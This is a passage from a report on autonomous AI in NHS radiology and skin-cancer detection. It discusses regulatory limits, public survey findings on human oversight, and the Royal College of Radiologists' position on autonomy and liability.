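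The same problem affects a proposed way round radiation law. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) describes a conference discussion in which objections to autonomous reporting seemed to fade if a radiologist signed off each automatic report and the hospital had robust quality checks. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* advises staff who use fracture software to evaluate the complete study and all its images. A signature without that evaluation is unlikely to be enough, and a radiologist who evaluated every normal X-ray this way would save little time.

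### What the public means by human oversight

According to the MHRA, the National Commission found broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided it is safe, people know when it is being used and human oversight is "meaningful". The 78 people in the Health Foundation and Ipsos workshops put accuracy first and human oversight close behind. These two priorities could conflict if a tool proved more accurate without a clinician than with one.

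In the Commission's wider research, participants in small online groups of young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities wanted AI to support professional judgement. They also wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out. A Health Foundation review of 32 UK studies found that people were comfortable with AI when professionals continued to oversee decisions and take responsibility for them. Most people therefore seem to understand oversight as a professional taking part in decisions about their own care, so an annual audit of the software might not satisfy them.

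Ipsos also surveyed 2,214 UK adults in December 2025. Respondents found every use of AI less acceptable without human oversight, with the largest drop for high-risk clinical uses. Many thought AI should be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals. That is a much higher standard than matching the average reader, and no AI tool used in the NHS has been shown to meet it.

People may be more willing to accept automation when it is offered to them. The 86% consent rate at the two skin cancer sites is hard to reconcile with strong public opposition. But those patients were worried about a possible cancer, and the offer came with an NHS hospital's assurance, whereas survey respondents were mostly considering hypothetical uses.

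The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a study in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between imaginary AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and especially to GPs. Participants preferred tools that a professional uses in a GP surgery to ones that patients use alone at home. This suggests that DERM Zero might be more acceptable in a surgery than as a home test.

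### The Royal College of Radiologists' position

The Royal College of Radiologists opposes autonomous AI in radiology for now but does not rule it out. In its January 2026 position, the college describes such AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but accepts that it could in time play a greater part in diagnosis. It wants stronger evidence for tools that are more autonomous or could affect patients more. In a poll the college commissioned, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology, provided there was enough clinical oversight.

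The college took a firmer position in *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, a joint statement with the professional bodies for radiographers and medical physicists that calls for AI to "enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". The two positions are compatible if software takes over only the simplest cases. However, radiologists might then spend all day on difficult images, and trainees would see fewer normal ones. The college wants hospitals to address effects on training and workflow before they introduce any AI.

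It also calls for a national discussion of liability, including liability for fully autonomous tools. One option it mentions would make the manufacturer solely liable when no clinician is involved. That would give companies a strong reason to limit their software to cases where it is very unlikely to be wrong, but might also raise prices or drive smaller suppliers out of the market.
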